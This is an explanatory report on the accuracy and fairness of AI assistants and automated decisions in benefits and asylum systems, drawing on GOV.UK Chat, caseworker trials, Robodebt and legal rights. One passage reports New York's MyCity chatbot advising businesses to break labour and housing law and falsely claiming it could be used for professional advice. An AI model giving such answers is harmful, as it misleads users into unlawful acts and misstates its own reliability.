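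In the same pilot, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, and the Home Office removed them. If it also left those cases out when it reviewed the decisions, the finding about quality doesn't show what happens when a caseworker relies on a bad summary. The 22% failure rate since then may mean the tool performed worse in wider use, or the experts applied a stricter test.

Open Rights Group also questions the time savings. Monthly asylum decisions since April were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. But staffing and the mix of cases could easily have had a bigger effect than a tool that saves 23 minutes, so these figures are poor evidence for or against the time savings.

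The policy search tool gets even less checking. Anna Turley, the minister responsible for asylum, confirmed in August that testing of it had ended. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports that three barristers consider parts of this use likely to be unlawful, particularly where applicants don't know about it. Open Rights Group commissioned the opinion, and no court seems to have ruled on the question. According to Chiusi's *Automated Discrimination* (2026), the Home Office is also trying or using AI to estimate asylum seekers' ages and to prioritize immigration cases.

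### AI in US benefit agencies

American states are adopting AI partly to handle the extra work created by Congress's stricter work requirements and more frequent renewals for Medicaid and SNAP, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*. Some are introducing chatbots to answer Medicaid recipients' questions about eligibility. Florida's 2027 budget includes money for an AI system to check SNAP eligibility, and New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on unemployment claims.

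Arkansas used an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people received through Medicaid, and thousands of them lost hours. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state, told Axios that for more than a year and a half it had nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked. During that time, a recipient who asked the state why her hours had fallen could not have got a proper answer.

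Agencies also make many mistakes without AI. Magesh and colleagues cite a figure that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect. That probably includes procedural faults, such as an unclear notice, so fewer than 44% of the people denied may have been eligible. But if the error rate is anywhere near that, a good automated system could help many claimants.

Magesh and colleagues tested whether AI would help officials at Colorado's unemployment agency. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an official has to send follow-up questions. The researchers trained a model to suggest topics and draft the questions. They ran a randomized trial on old cases to compare officials using the model, officials working without it, and the model alone. The agency's quality reviewers judged the results.

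The questions written with AI were much better than those in the agency's old records, and officials liked the system. But officials who worked without it in the trial performed just as well and were just as fast. Perhaps people worked more carefully because they knew they were in a study. An agency that looked only at its old records and a staff survey would have judged the AI a success. The trial did suggest AI might make officials more consistent with one another, which would help claimants whose result now depends on who handles the case.

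### Decisions and advice

The biggest difference between automated decisions and an assistant's advice is that an automated decision takes effect even if the person does nothing. Mia's debt stood unless she disproved it. An assistant's wrong answer does harm only if the user believes it, although that belief may lead the user to do nothing, as when the cashier in Alabama doesn't report her shorter hours.

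In the earlier formula, an automated decision raises the chance that a wrong answer is acted on to nearly 100%. If Ray and Dana faced automated decisions that were wrong 20% of the time, their risks would change as follows:

| Invented figures | Dana | Ray | Ray's risk compared with Dana's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting mistake from an assistant's advice | 0.04 | 0.128 | 3.2 times |
| Lasting mistake from an automated decision | 0.08 | 0.16 | 2 times |

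Both are worse off with automated decisions than with bad advice, but the gap between them is wider with advice because Dana is better at spotting a bad answer. That skill doesn't help her against a debt that applies whether or not she believes it. The government cases therefore probably overstate how often bad advice will lead to a loss, but they may understate how unequally the losses will fall.

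Advice resembles automated decisions more closely in how one mistake can spread. A caseworker who misremembers the SNAP age limit misleads only her own clients, but an assistant that relies on outdated pages could give the same wrong limit to every 57-year-old who asks, and those who check with another chatbot may get the same wrong answer. Still, an assistant's answers vary with the wording and details of each question, so most of its errors are probably less uniform than Robodebt's.

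AI assistants' errors are harder to put right than Robodebt's because they are scattered across separate conversations. Lawyers could challenge Robodebt's single formula on behalf of everyone, and the government had a record of each debt and payment. No agency has a list of the people misled by an assistant. In both situations, the individual usually has to prove that something went wrong. Mia's payslips would have cleared her debt, but a saved chat may prove only that ChatGPT gave bad advice.

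Some uses of AI fall between advice and decisions. The asylum summary is formally advice to a caseworker, but the applicant can't reject it and may never see it, so for her it is closer to a decision. When a state chatbot tells someone she isn't eligible for SNAP, that is also formally advice, but if she believes it, the effect is much like a denial without the right to a hearing.

An assistant might also have helped the people in these cases. It could have explained Mia's letter, shown her why the average was wrong, listed the payslips she needed and drafted her appeal. That would have been valuable to people who gave up because they didn't understand the calculation. The assistant would have been less reliable on whether averaging was legal, because the government was defending the practice and the tribunal's decisions against it were unpublished. It also couldn't have helped a Michigan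 claimant who never saw the notice, or a Dutch parent before the court changed its position.

AI companies can correct a mistake much faster than these governments did. Simpson and colleagues saw many model errors disappear within weeks, whereas Australia took about three years to end averaging after public criticism became heavy. But a better model doesn't help people who have already acted on the old answer. A company could search saved chats to find them, with some loss of privacy, but it would miss anyone who had deleted the conversation or used the assistant without an account. A state agency whose own chatbot gave out the wrong age limit could do better if claimants had logged in, because the agency would know whom to write to and which of them had since lost benefits.

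## Safeguards built into the assistant

Stopping a wrong answer is easier than finding the people who acted on it. Developers try to prevent wrong answers by controlling which documents an assistant uses, when it answers and how it words its answers. But several of these safeguards depend on the user reading carefully, so they protect Dana better than Ray.

### Grounding and clarifying questions

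Grounding means making a model answer from a chosen set of documents that it looks up first. The UK's Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, used this method to build GOV.UK Chat on Anthropic's Claude models. A question goes through these steps, according to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the technology ministry's official record of the system, and the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026):

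1. Software rejects the question if it contains anything that looks like a phone number, an email address or a credit card number.
2. Claude decides whether the message is, for example, a greeting, a request for advice or a question that GOV.UK can answer.
3. A search of about 100,000 GOV.UK pages finds the passages closest in meaning to the question, and favors current and authoritative ones.
4. Claude writes an answer from those passages, with links to the pages.
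5. A model checks the draft for quality, tone and any advice before the user sees it.

The first step could block people who need help with reading. Someone who can't follow a letter about her benefits may paste in all of it, including the office's phone number. The software checks only for the pattern of a phone number, so it would probably reject her question.

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% on the earliest benchmark to 90%, partly because the underlying models improved. The team measured this itself, using experts and automated tools, and counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that fail are incomplete.

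In the first pilot of GOV.UK Chat, some people got no answer because of how they had phrased their question. The team then let the assistant ask users what they meant, and it now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. The change probably helps people with weak writing skills, but the team gives no earlier rate for comparison.

A clearly worded question can still lack an important fact. In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a British organization, tried GOV.UK Chat on common tax questions for *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). It asked whether a person with a £33,000 pension has to pay back their winter heating payment, and the chatbot answered no. But the rule depends on total taxable income, so someone with another £3,000 from a part-time job would be over the £35,000 limit. The answer then suggested checking the limit, but a person who struggles with reading might stop at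 "no". The chatbot would have avoided the problem by first asking about other income. Follow-up questions of this kind produced the largest gains in the SNAP tests.

Grounding also didn't stop GOV.UK Chat from telling LITRG that someone who gave a house to their sister would owe no capital gains tax, when tax may well be due. LITRG found lower accuracy than the government's figure of 90%, but its test was small and covered only tax.

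### Who can use GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat opened quietly to users of the GOV.UK app on March 26, 2026, and launched officially on May 14. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, and benefits were among the most popular subjects, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The team reports "the same level of performance" as in the latest pilot but gives no new accuracy figure. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users, so fewer than 2% had tried the chatbot before the official launch.

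The government promises "clear, accessible language, without requiring digital expertise" in *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*. But the chatbot supports only English and requires a fairly recent phone, according to Big Issue's *Government launches new AI chatbot*. Lizzie Cho, who runs a London community charity, told the magazine it would probably help people with higher literacy who already trust the system, but might leave out those in the most urgent need.

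The published results don't show whether she is right, because they aren't split by literacy, language or disability. Accuracy could differ widely between groups and still average 90%. If 18% of users had low literacy, the share in England, and got accurate answers only 75% of the time, the average would still be about 90% if everyone else got them 93% of the time. The people in the second pilot may also have had better digital skills than most, since they used Apple's system for testing unfinished apps. The assessments listed in DSIT's October 2025 record cover data protection and security but not equality.

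The GOV.UK Chat team is now working on ways to help people ask their first question, especially those with little experience of AI, according to the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026).

### When to decline to answer

The government's figures imply that, of every 100 questions within GOV.UK Chat's scope, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. The Government Digital Service thinks a partial answer or none is better than a misleading one, and the Open Data Institute takes a similar view. Whether they are right depends on what the person does next.

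If the chatbot also answered the other 12 questions and got half of them right, Ray would do equally well, because he would otherwise guess and be right half the time. Dana would be better off if the chatbot declined, because she would then ask her friend at the legal aid office, who is right 95% of the time. Someone who would give up without an answer might be better off if the chatbot tried.

An assistant should answer if

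chance the answer is wrong × cost of a wrong answer < cost of getting no answer

The cost of getting no answer depends on the person's other options. If a mistake costs $300, getting no answer costs an average of $150 for Ray, who guesses wrong half the time, and $15 for Dana. Amina, the work-permit holder in the earlier example, could pay a lawyer $500 to check which citizenship box to tick.

| Invented figures | Cost of a wrong answer | Cost of getting no answer | How likely the answer must be to be right |
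|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | $300 | $150 | Over 50% |
| Dana | $300 | $15 | Over 95% |
| Amina | $500,000 | $500 | Over 99.9% |

No single cutoff suits all three. A strict cutoff protects Amina but leaves Ray guessing, and it leaves Amina guessing too if she can't afford a lawyer. The assistant also has to judge how likely its answer is to be right and find out what other help the person has.

It makes sense to be stricter about telling people they don't qualify for a benefit than about telling them they may. If an assistant wrongly tells Elena, the retired cleaner, that she may qualify for SNAP, she wastes an afternoon on an application, but if it wrongly tells her she doesn't qualify, she could lose $108 a month. Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK told Big Issue that he would be concerned if GOV.UK Chat gave any information that could put people off claiming.

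Refusals may also affect some people more than others. GOV.UK Chat doesn't give advice, so asking "Should I claim Pension Credit?" might get a less useful reply than asking "Who can get Pension Credit?" People used to official language are more likely to ask the second question.

The assistant can often give part of an answer. In Vals AI's Missouri example, the model couldn't confirm when unspent benefits expire, but it gave advice that was safe under either possible rule.

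### Rule engines

A rule engine is ordinary code that applies a government program's rules, so the AI model only has to collect the facts. *PeerCoPilot* (Mo, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that works this way, which staff at a New Jersey mental health organization use while helping clients. GPT-4 picks out details such as the client's age, monthly income and savings, and passes them to formulas that the researchers wrote by hand from government websites. The formulas estimate which benefits the client can probably get.

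The code does the same arithmetic every time, but it can start from a wrong fact. Suppose a program has an income limit of $1,700 a month before tax. Ray says he makes $1,600, which is his take-home pay, but he earns $1,850 before tax. The code compares $1,600 with the limit and wrongly finds that he qualifies. If a decision needs five facts and the model gets each one right 97% of the time, independently, all five will be right only 86% of the time.

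Simpson and colleagues' tests of a rule engine, described earlier, avoided this problem because they started from a neat list of facts. With real users, an assistant could read the facts back to them before calculating anything. Ray may not know the income rule, but he can answer "Is $1,600 your pay before tax?" if someone shows him where to look on his pay stub.

PeerCoPilot suggests local services with the help of a database of more than 1,300 services that staff have vetted. In one comparison, staff had verified 92% of the services it suggested, against 48% for a GPT model without the database. But on a housing case, experts rated the GPT model's suggestions higher, at 4.4 out of 5 to PeerCoPilot's 3.7, because the database had few housing entries. Mo and colleagues' main results cover these service suggestions, so they don't show how often PeerCoPilot's eligibility estimates are right.

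The code can also be wrong. If a programmer enters 54 as the top age for SNAP's time limit, the engine will give the wrong result to every 57-year-old the limit applies to, much as Robodebt repeated one bad formula. But a single correction fixes the rule for everyone who asks afterwards.

AI models can help turn benefit rules into code. In 2024, a Georgetown University team tested this on SNAP and Medicaid rules from seven states for Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*. The models did better with detailed instructions and simple rules, but people still needed to check the output for complex rules. The team mainly used GPT-4o, so today's models would probably do much better.

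The documents caused some of the difficulties. California's SNAP manual ran to 1,395 pages. Part of the state's Medicaid plan was a scan with some of the revoked rules crossed out in pen, and a model that missed the pen marks could put a revoked rule into the code. Outsiders also had no official code to compare theirs with, because no US agency had made its eligibility code open source.

### Plain language

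Simplifying an answer can make it wrong. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, a common measure of reading difficulty, estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

Here are three ways to answer the 57-year-old cashier in Alabama, whose week has fallen to 15 hours:

| Answer | Grade | Right for her? |
|---|---|---|
| You do not have to report a drop in income unless the work time limit applies to you and your hours fall below 20 a week. | 9.5 | Yes |
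| You do not have to report a drop in income. | 2.5 | No |
| Do you work less than 20 hours a week? Tell the SNAP office. | 0.6 | Yes |

The second answer is easier than the first only because it leaves out the exception. The third is the easiest and still protects her, although it would lead some people to report when they don't need to. A developer who checked only the grade could approve the second. Cahyono's experiment suggests this is a real risk, because models left out critical points more often when users wanted short, simple answers.

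Long answers cause trouble too. Even the trained staff who tried PeerCoPilot found some of its answers too wordy to take in quickly.

Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* recommends using clients' own words instead of an agency's terms. The nonprofit also suggests giving people options to click so they don't have to write a question. This works well for common problems, but someone whose situation isn't listed may pick the nearest option and get an answer meant for somebody else.

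### Voice and translation

Voice input helped many of the SNAP recipients whom Propel watched, because they did not have to type. America.gov, which the US government launched in September 2026 with Google as its technology partner, accepts spoken questions and draws on more than 29,000 official sources, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026).

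A spoken answer is hard to skim, so a deadline in the middle of it is easy to miss. Following the text while listening can help, but a fault in GOV.UK Chat stopped the screen from scrolling to the words being read during very long answers on Android phones, according to Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access*.

Translation can change a fact before the assistant applies any rule. Suppose Rosa, who speaks Spanish, is paid $800 "quincenal", which usually means twice a month. She earns $1,600 a month, under the invented $1,700 limit. If the assistant translates the word as "biweekly", a rule engine could calculate her pay from 26 paychecks a year instead of 24. Her monthly income would then come out as $1,733, and she would wrongly fail the test. As with the mistranslated asylum statement, a helper who reads only English wouldn't notice the error.

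If the official pages are only in English, keeping each form's English name beside the translation would at least help Rosa find the right form. Mo and colleagues think translation and spoken answers could get more people to use PeerCoPilot, which had neither feature when they wrote.

### Disclaimers and the MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions. It was supposed to give trusted information from more than 2,000 city web pages, and it carried a warning that it might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content".

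In March 2024, The Markup, a news organization, and the local newsroom THE CITY revealed that New York City's AI chatbot was telling businesses to break the law. It said employers could take a cut of workers' tips and landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. The city responded with a stronger warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it replied, "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice," according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024).

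The city later improved some answers and seemed to narrow the questions the chatbot would answer. But in March 2025, while the chatbot was still in testing, the city expanded its subject matter from business to city services in general. That December, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot still didn't answer accurately and consistently. Mayor Zohran Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" in January 2026, and the city had taken it down by February 4, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). It had stayed online for almost two years after the first reports of unlawful advice.

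The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that some users in an early pilot of GOV.UK Chat dismissed the risk of mistakes because they trusted the GOV.UK name. The team has since cut three introductory messages about the technology and its mistakes to one, which should make the warning easier to read. But a general warning doesn't show users which part of an answer to doubt.

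A user who takes the warning seriously has to check the answer. Under "human review", DSIT's record describes only the user checking the linked pages. LITRG similarly advises people to read the whole answer, follow the links and keep screenshots. The advice is sensible, but most of it requires the skill that Ray lacks. Computer Weekly reported that Android users with an external keyboard couldn't select individual links in GOV.UK Chat's answers.

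Warnings about accuracy also don't correct other misunderstandings. Code for America reports that nearly half of the users of Wanda, the virtual assistant for New York State's food program for mothers and young children, thought they were starting an application. Someone who believes she has applied could wait weeks for a decision that isn't coming. "You have not applied yet" would help her more than "AI can make mistakes". For the cashier, a useful warning would be "Call the SNAP office before you decide not to report."

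### Instructions for AI systems

An agency can also publish instructions for chatbots it doesn't control. An llms.txt file is a short text file on a website that lists the pages an AI model should treat as authoritative and the questions it should refer to a hotline. Maryland is one of only two US states and territories with such a file, according to Vals AI. In its file, Maryland tells models to direct people to official channels for emergency alerts instead of paraphrasing the alerts.

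A state can publish a file for AI assistants to follow. This costs the state little and, unlike a disclaimer, doesn't require the user to do anything. However, it helps only if the assistant finds and follows the file, and nothing forces AI companies to ensure that. Vals AI recommends these files, but its SNAP test didn't measure whether they improve answers.

The pages in the file also have to be complete. If Alabama pointed models to its page on simplified reporting, the models could repeat the advice that misleads the cashier. And a Missouri file wouldn't help a model find the state's rule on unspent benefits while the memos are behind a password.

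## Human help and when to hand over to it

An assistant that can't open Missouri's policy memos can still pass the user to someone who can, which is called escalation. Many agencies and charities go further and put a member of staff between the AI and the claimant, known as a human in the loop. Both depend on the person involved getting the answer right and having time to give it.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

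*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested how caseworkers respond to a chatbot's right and wrong suggestions. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 multiple-choice questions each about California's version of SNAP and asked them not to look anything up. Many of the questions were hard because they drew on mistakes that auditors find in real SNAP cases.

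Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers decided in advance how many suggestions would be wrong, so the chatbot was right 53% of the time for some caseworkers and always right for others.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% | – |
| 53% to 73% | 57% | 8 |
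| 80% to 93% | 73% | 24 |
| 96% to 100% | 76% | 27 |

Even the weakest chatbots helped caseworkers a little. But the gains leveled off once the chatbot was right about 80% of the time, and caseworkers with a nearly perfect chatbot still got almost a quarter of the questions wrong. On hard questions, accuracy rose from 22% without a chatbot to 65% with one that was always right, though caseworkers would have scored 100% if they had copied its every suggestion.

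Wrong suggestions did a lot of damage. These are the results for the 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion:

| What the caseworker saw | Easy | Medium | Hard | All 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 75% | 54% | 22% | 38% |
| Right suggestion | 85% | 79% | 68% | 73% |
| Wrong suggestion | 30% | 22% | 13% | 19% |

The caseworkers did half as well with a wrong suggestion as with none, so they did not reliably catch errors. On easy questions their accuracy fell by 60%, which the paper rounds to two-thirds, so wrong suggestions led many of them to miss questions they would otherwise have got right. The 60% figure is rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy.

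The table also allows an estimate of what a client would hear. If a chatbot is right with probability p on questions like these, then

chance the caseworker is right = 0.73 × p + 0.19 × (1 − p)

For a chatbot that is right 85% of the time, this gives caseworkers who use it an accuracy of 65%, much better than the 38% they managed alone but worse than the chatbot's 85%. On these figures, caseworkers improve on the chatbot's answers only if it is right less than about 41% of the time.

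The study doesn't show that clients should skip the caseworker. The test supplied all the relevant facts about each client, whereas a real caseworker has to draw them out, and can also check the manual or phone the agency. Gosciak and colleagues also chose the most plausible wrong suggestions they had, which made errors harder to spot. The chatbot that inspired the study, built by the company Nava, was 85% accurate when it picked from a list of options but 76% accurate when it answered in its own words.

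Still, the results should worry any agency that relies on staff to catch errors. The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy. They said they followed about 70% of its suggestions, and they didn't follow accurate chatbots noticeably more than inaccurate ones. Experience made little difference. Members of the public also struggle to tell good answers from bad, but an agency may expect its staff to do better.

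The 90% caseworker accuracy assumed in earlier examples may be fair for routine questions, but it is far too high for questions like these. A state's own SNAP staff may score higher than nonprofit caseworkers, because the latter often cover a dozen or more programs.

### AI tools in working offices

Nava also tried its chatbot for 14 weeks with 61 caseworkers in six Los Angeles organizations. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that about 65% of the caseworkers with access used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use fell over time. The answers read at a 10th- to 12th-grade level, so a caseworker would have had to simplify them for someone like Ray.

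The case study says the chatbot improves accuracy by 40%. That figure seems to come from the experiment, not the pilot. In the experiment, scores rose from 49% to 70% with chatbots of every quality combined. The pilot's evidence on whether the chatbot made caseworkers' jobs easier was inconclusive.

Staff can also misjudge how much an AI tool helps them. In the Colorado unemployment trial by Magesh and colleagues, half of the eight officials thought the tool saved time, but it saved an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tool did seem to help two officials. Reviewers had rated the questions they wrote without it below their colleagues', and the gap disappeared when they used it. Two people are too few to prove much, but AI may help claimants most when a weaker official handles their case.

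Advisers at Citizens Advice, a network of British charities, put clients' difficult questions to Caddy, an AI tool that drafts answers from trusted sources. A supervisor reviews every draft before the adviser sees it, according to SCVO's *Building Caddy, an AI support tool for advisor teams* (2025). Citizens Advice also insists that clients always speak to a human, Stanford Law School reports.

In a randomized trial, 80% of Caddy's drafts were good enough to pass on unchanged, and advisers had an approved answer in about four minutes, according to DSIT's *Caddy*. Advisers with the tool were twice as likely to say they felt confident giving advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's problem. DSIT doesn't explain who judged whether a problem was resolved.

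Supervisors may approve drafts that are wrong. Suppose 15 of every 100 drafts contain a mistake. If supervisors caught one in five of those mistakes, roughly the rate at which the Los Angeles caseworkers overcame a wrong suggestion, 12 would reach advisers. Three would still get through if supervisors caught four in five. Nobody seems to have published the real rate, but it is probably higher than one in five, because checking is the supervisor's whole task and the sources are at hand.

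### What should trigger a hand-over

The simplest way to trigger a handover is a button that lets the user ask for a person. It leaves the user in control, but someone who doesn't know an answer is wrong has no reason to press it. In the invented example, Dana acts on 50% of wrong answers and Ray on 80%. If both pressed the button whenever they doubted a wrong answer, Dana would reach a person for 10 of 20 wrong answers and Ray for 4.

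The chat tool that Propel tested for missing SNAP deposits alerted staff when it couldn't help, rather than relying on the user to do so. This works only if the software detects that it can't help. Models seldom do, judging by how rarely they declined to answer in the British test of government questions.

Propel's app tracks when each user's deposit normally arrives, so it could also detect a missing one and offer help before the user started a conversation, even if they didn't know a form was overdue. A state agency could do the same for households about to lose benefits because of a missing report. ChatGPT can't do this because it has no access to anyone's SNAP record.

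A general-purpose assistant can still react to what is at stake in the conversation. None of these triggers requires the model to detect its own mistake:

| Trigger | Possible sign | Why a person should step in |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | A pasted letter gives a date next week | There may be no time to correct a wrong answer |
| Denial notice | "They closed my case" | The time limit for requesting a hearing is running |
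| Immigration status | The user mentions a work permit | A wrong answer on a form can be irreversible |
| Distress | "I have no food for the kids" | The household may qualify for emergency help |
| Repeated confusion | The user asks the same thing three times | The explanation isn't working |

No published study seems to compare these triggers with a button. As a rough illustration, suppose the triggers send 30 of Ray's 100 questions to a person, including 12 of the 20 that the assistant got wrong, and that the person always answers correctly. Ray's chance of a lasting mistake falls from 0.128 to 0.051 per question, and with the same triggers Dana's falls from 0.04 to 0.016. His risk is still 3.2 times hers, but the triggers prevent about 8 lasting mistakes per 100 questions for him, compared with about 2 for her.

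However, 18 of those 30 questions already had a correct answer. Looser triggers would catch more errors but waste more staff time. Triggers can also miss people. Software that looks for signs of distress may find none in a four-word message, and someone who finds typing hard may give up before asking three times.

### What to pass on, and to whom

A hand-over should not make the user start again. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) include having to explain a case to one contact after another in their list of psychological burdens that AI could reduce. Whoever takes over needs the deadline, the user's preferred language and a copy of any letter. They also need to see what the assistant told the user, so they can correct any mistakes. Relying on an AI summary alone is risky, as the Home Office's asylum summaries showed.

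The right person to help depends on the problem. A SNAP official can open the case file and fix an error in it. But if an assistant sent the official Luis's conversation about his weekend job, it would report him for undeclared income before he got any advice. Amina needs an immigration lawyer to check her form, and a benefits official could easily give her the wrong answer. A nonprofit caseworker can give independent help but usually can't see the state's file. The assistant should therefore name the recipient and ask the user's permission before sending anything.

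Propel's employees could take over cases because the chat test had only about 1,000 users. Propel doesn't report how many cases they took over. If 5% of users needed 20 minutes of an employee's help each month, 1,000 users would require about 17 hours of work a month. If all 200,000 people who miss a deposit each month used the tool, they would require about 3,300 hours, enough work for 21 full-time employees.

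### When the phone line is full

Referring someone to a crowded phone line may not help them. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) modeled Missouri's SNAP call centers using records from the lawsuit *Holmes v. Knodell*. Applicants had to phone the state for an interview, and some called 10 or 20 times without getting through. Nearly half of the state's denials were for procedural reasons.

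Federal guidance on call centers mentions a standard staffing formula called Erlang-A. It treats people who hang up as gone for good, so every caller who gives up shortens the queue. SNAP applicants tend to call back, because they have no other way to get the benefit. In simplified form:

calls = people who need to call ÷ (1 − share of calls that end in a hang-up × share of those callers who try again)

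Suppose 600 people need to call and 90% of those who hang up try again. The center gets about 1,230 calls if 57% of calls end in a hang-up, as they did at Missouri's busiest center, and about 730 if 20% do. Extra staff therefore answer more calls and also reduce the number of repeat calls.

The full model by Daw and colleagues also counts people who call back to supply missing documents or to renew. They estimate that one center that had 52 staff would need 194 to cut the average wait to under a minute, compared with 125 under the Erlang-A queueing model. These estimates rest partly on assumptions, because the state didn't record which calls were repeats.

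Missouri thought it needed at least 150 more staff. According to the model, 50 more would be enough if each call took half as long. The state could manage with no new staff if households renewed once a year instead of every six months, though that might require a change in federal policy.

An assistant can shorten the phone queue by answering simple questions. The Government Digital Service reported that some people who tried GOV.UK Chat said it saved them a call. But an assistant lengthens the queue if it ends every answer with "call the SNAP office" or if its mistakes lead people to call. When the wait is hours long, it would help more to book a callback or help the person send in a missing form. The assistant can't conduct the SNAP interview, because federal rules reserve it for civil service staff.

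### AI-written complaints

Assistants also create work for officials by making it easier to write to them. Newport City Council in Wales has reported a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that is "only growing", according to Thomas (2026) in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'*, also from November 2026, describes the same strain across UK public bodies. Complaints have become longer and more numerous, and staff have no extra budget to deal with them.

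In 11 jurisdictions, Schmitz and colleagues found 84 surges in demand on government services that officials or credible outsiders attributed to AI. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. Some letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages. These attributions don't prove that AI caused the surges, and some surges began before ChatGPT existed.

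More claims aren't necessarily a problem, because some may come from people who were owed money and couldn't have written the letter alone. However, Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that the German claimants were more likely to win. The bigger danger for people with low literacy is how governments respond. Governments can quickly introduce fees, require appointments or close online channels, and they had already added barriers of this kind in 14 of the 84 cases.

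Such barriers mainly deter people who are poor or have weak digital skills, and these people are also less likely to use AI. Someone who has never used a chatbot could wait longer because of other people's AI-written letters and then have to pay a new fee. Many places ban fees for welfare applications, so new fees are more likely for court claims and requests for information.

### The right to reach a human

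In the United States, the right to human review is strongest when the government takes benefits away. *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) held that the Constitution requires notice and a hearing before a neutral official. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a federal judge applied due process to Missouri's phone line and found that the state had wrongly denied benefits to people who couldn't get through for an interview. Daw and colleagues believe this was the first ruling of its kind. The ruling doesn't bind courts in other states, and no federal rule sets a maximum wait.

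SNAP rules also require bilingual staff or interpreters in areas where enough low-income households share a language. A White House memo from April 2025 gave federal agencies such as US Citizenship and Immigration Services a year to arrange human oversight and an appeals process for high-impact uses of AI, with some exceptions. The memo doesn't cover state SNAP offices.

In the UK, new rules on automated decisions took effect on February 5, 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. They allow more of these decisions than before, but people can contest a significant decision made about them without meaningful human involvement and ask for a human to step in. Public bodies must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, which can mean offering a phone call instead of a website. Dyslexia can count as a disability, but low literacy alone doesn't.

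The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has restricted fully automated decisions since May 2018. Where it allows them, people can usually demand human intervention. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a computer-generated credit score can count as a fully automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning might apply to an AI recommendation that an official almost always follows.

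The EU's AI Act goes further for systems that assess eligibility for benefits. It requires agencies to have trained people oversee them, and it mentions the tendency to rely on AI automatically, which the Los Angeles caseworkers showed. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and national governments then backed a new start date of December 2, 2027, so the duties probably don't apply yet.

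Most of these rights concern decisions, so they don't help someone like Elena, whom an assistant wrongly talked out of applying for SNAP. EU consumers buying financial services online have a broader right: since June 19, 2026, they have been able to insist on a human if the seller uses a chatbot. People asking a chatbot about benefits have no general right of that kind in the EU, the UK or the United States.

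## How to test assistants for these users

A developer can find many of an assistant's mistakes before anyone acts on them. But an accuracy score based on well-written questions doesn't show whether the assistant works for someone like Ray, who has low literacy. Four kinds of test come closer, though each leaves something out:

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the same question at several literacy levels | Whether wording alone makes answers worse | Which facts people leave out, or what they do with the answer |
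| Simulate a client who reveals facts only when asked | Whether the assistant asks for missing facts | How a confused person behaves |
| Run a randomized trial with low-literacy users | Whether people do better with the assistant than without it | Rare mistakes, or how people act when their own benefits are at stake |
| Follow case outcomes after launch | Whether people keep their benefits or homes | In many cases, whether the assistant made the difference |

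Rewriting and simulation are easy enough to repeat every time the model changes, but a trial can take so long that people are using newer models by the time the results appear.

### Rewriting the same question

A test might include the question "My hours fell from 25 to 15 a week. Do I have to tell the SNAP office?" and a low-literacy version, such as "they cut my hours 25 to 15 a week do i got to tell food stamp". Both contain the same facts, so if the second consistently gets worse answers, the wording is the cause. Testers should ask each version several times, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

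Rewriting a question can damage it, as often happened in the Harvard study of second-language English, so people should check that every version keeps the original facts. A better method is to use, with their permission, messages that people with low literacy have written or dictated, and have an expert write the polished version.

Testers can also leave out a fact that the answer depends on. Gosciak and colleagues wrote 770 SNAP questions for caseworkers, each with a short profile of the client, and the right answer to 25 of them depends on the profile. For example, an older or disabled client can deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment, but other clients can't. A tester could omit the client's age and health and see whether the assistant asks about them, covers both cases or guesses.

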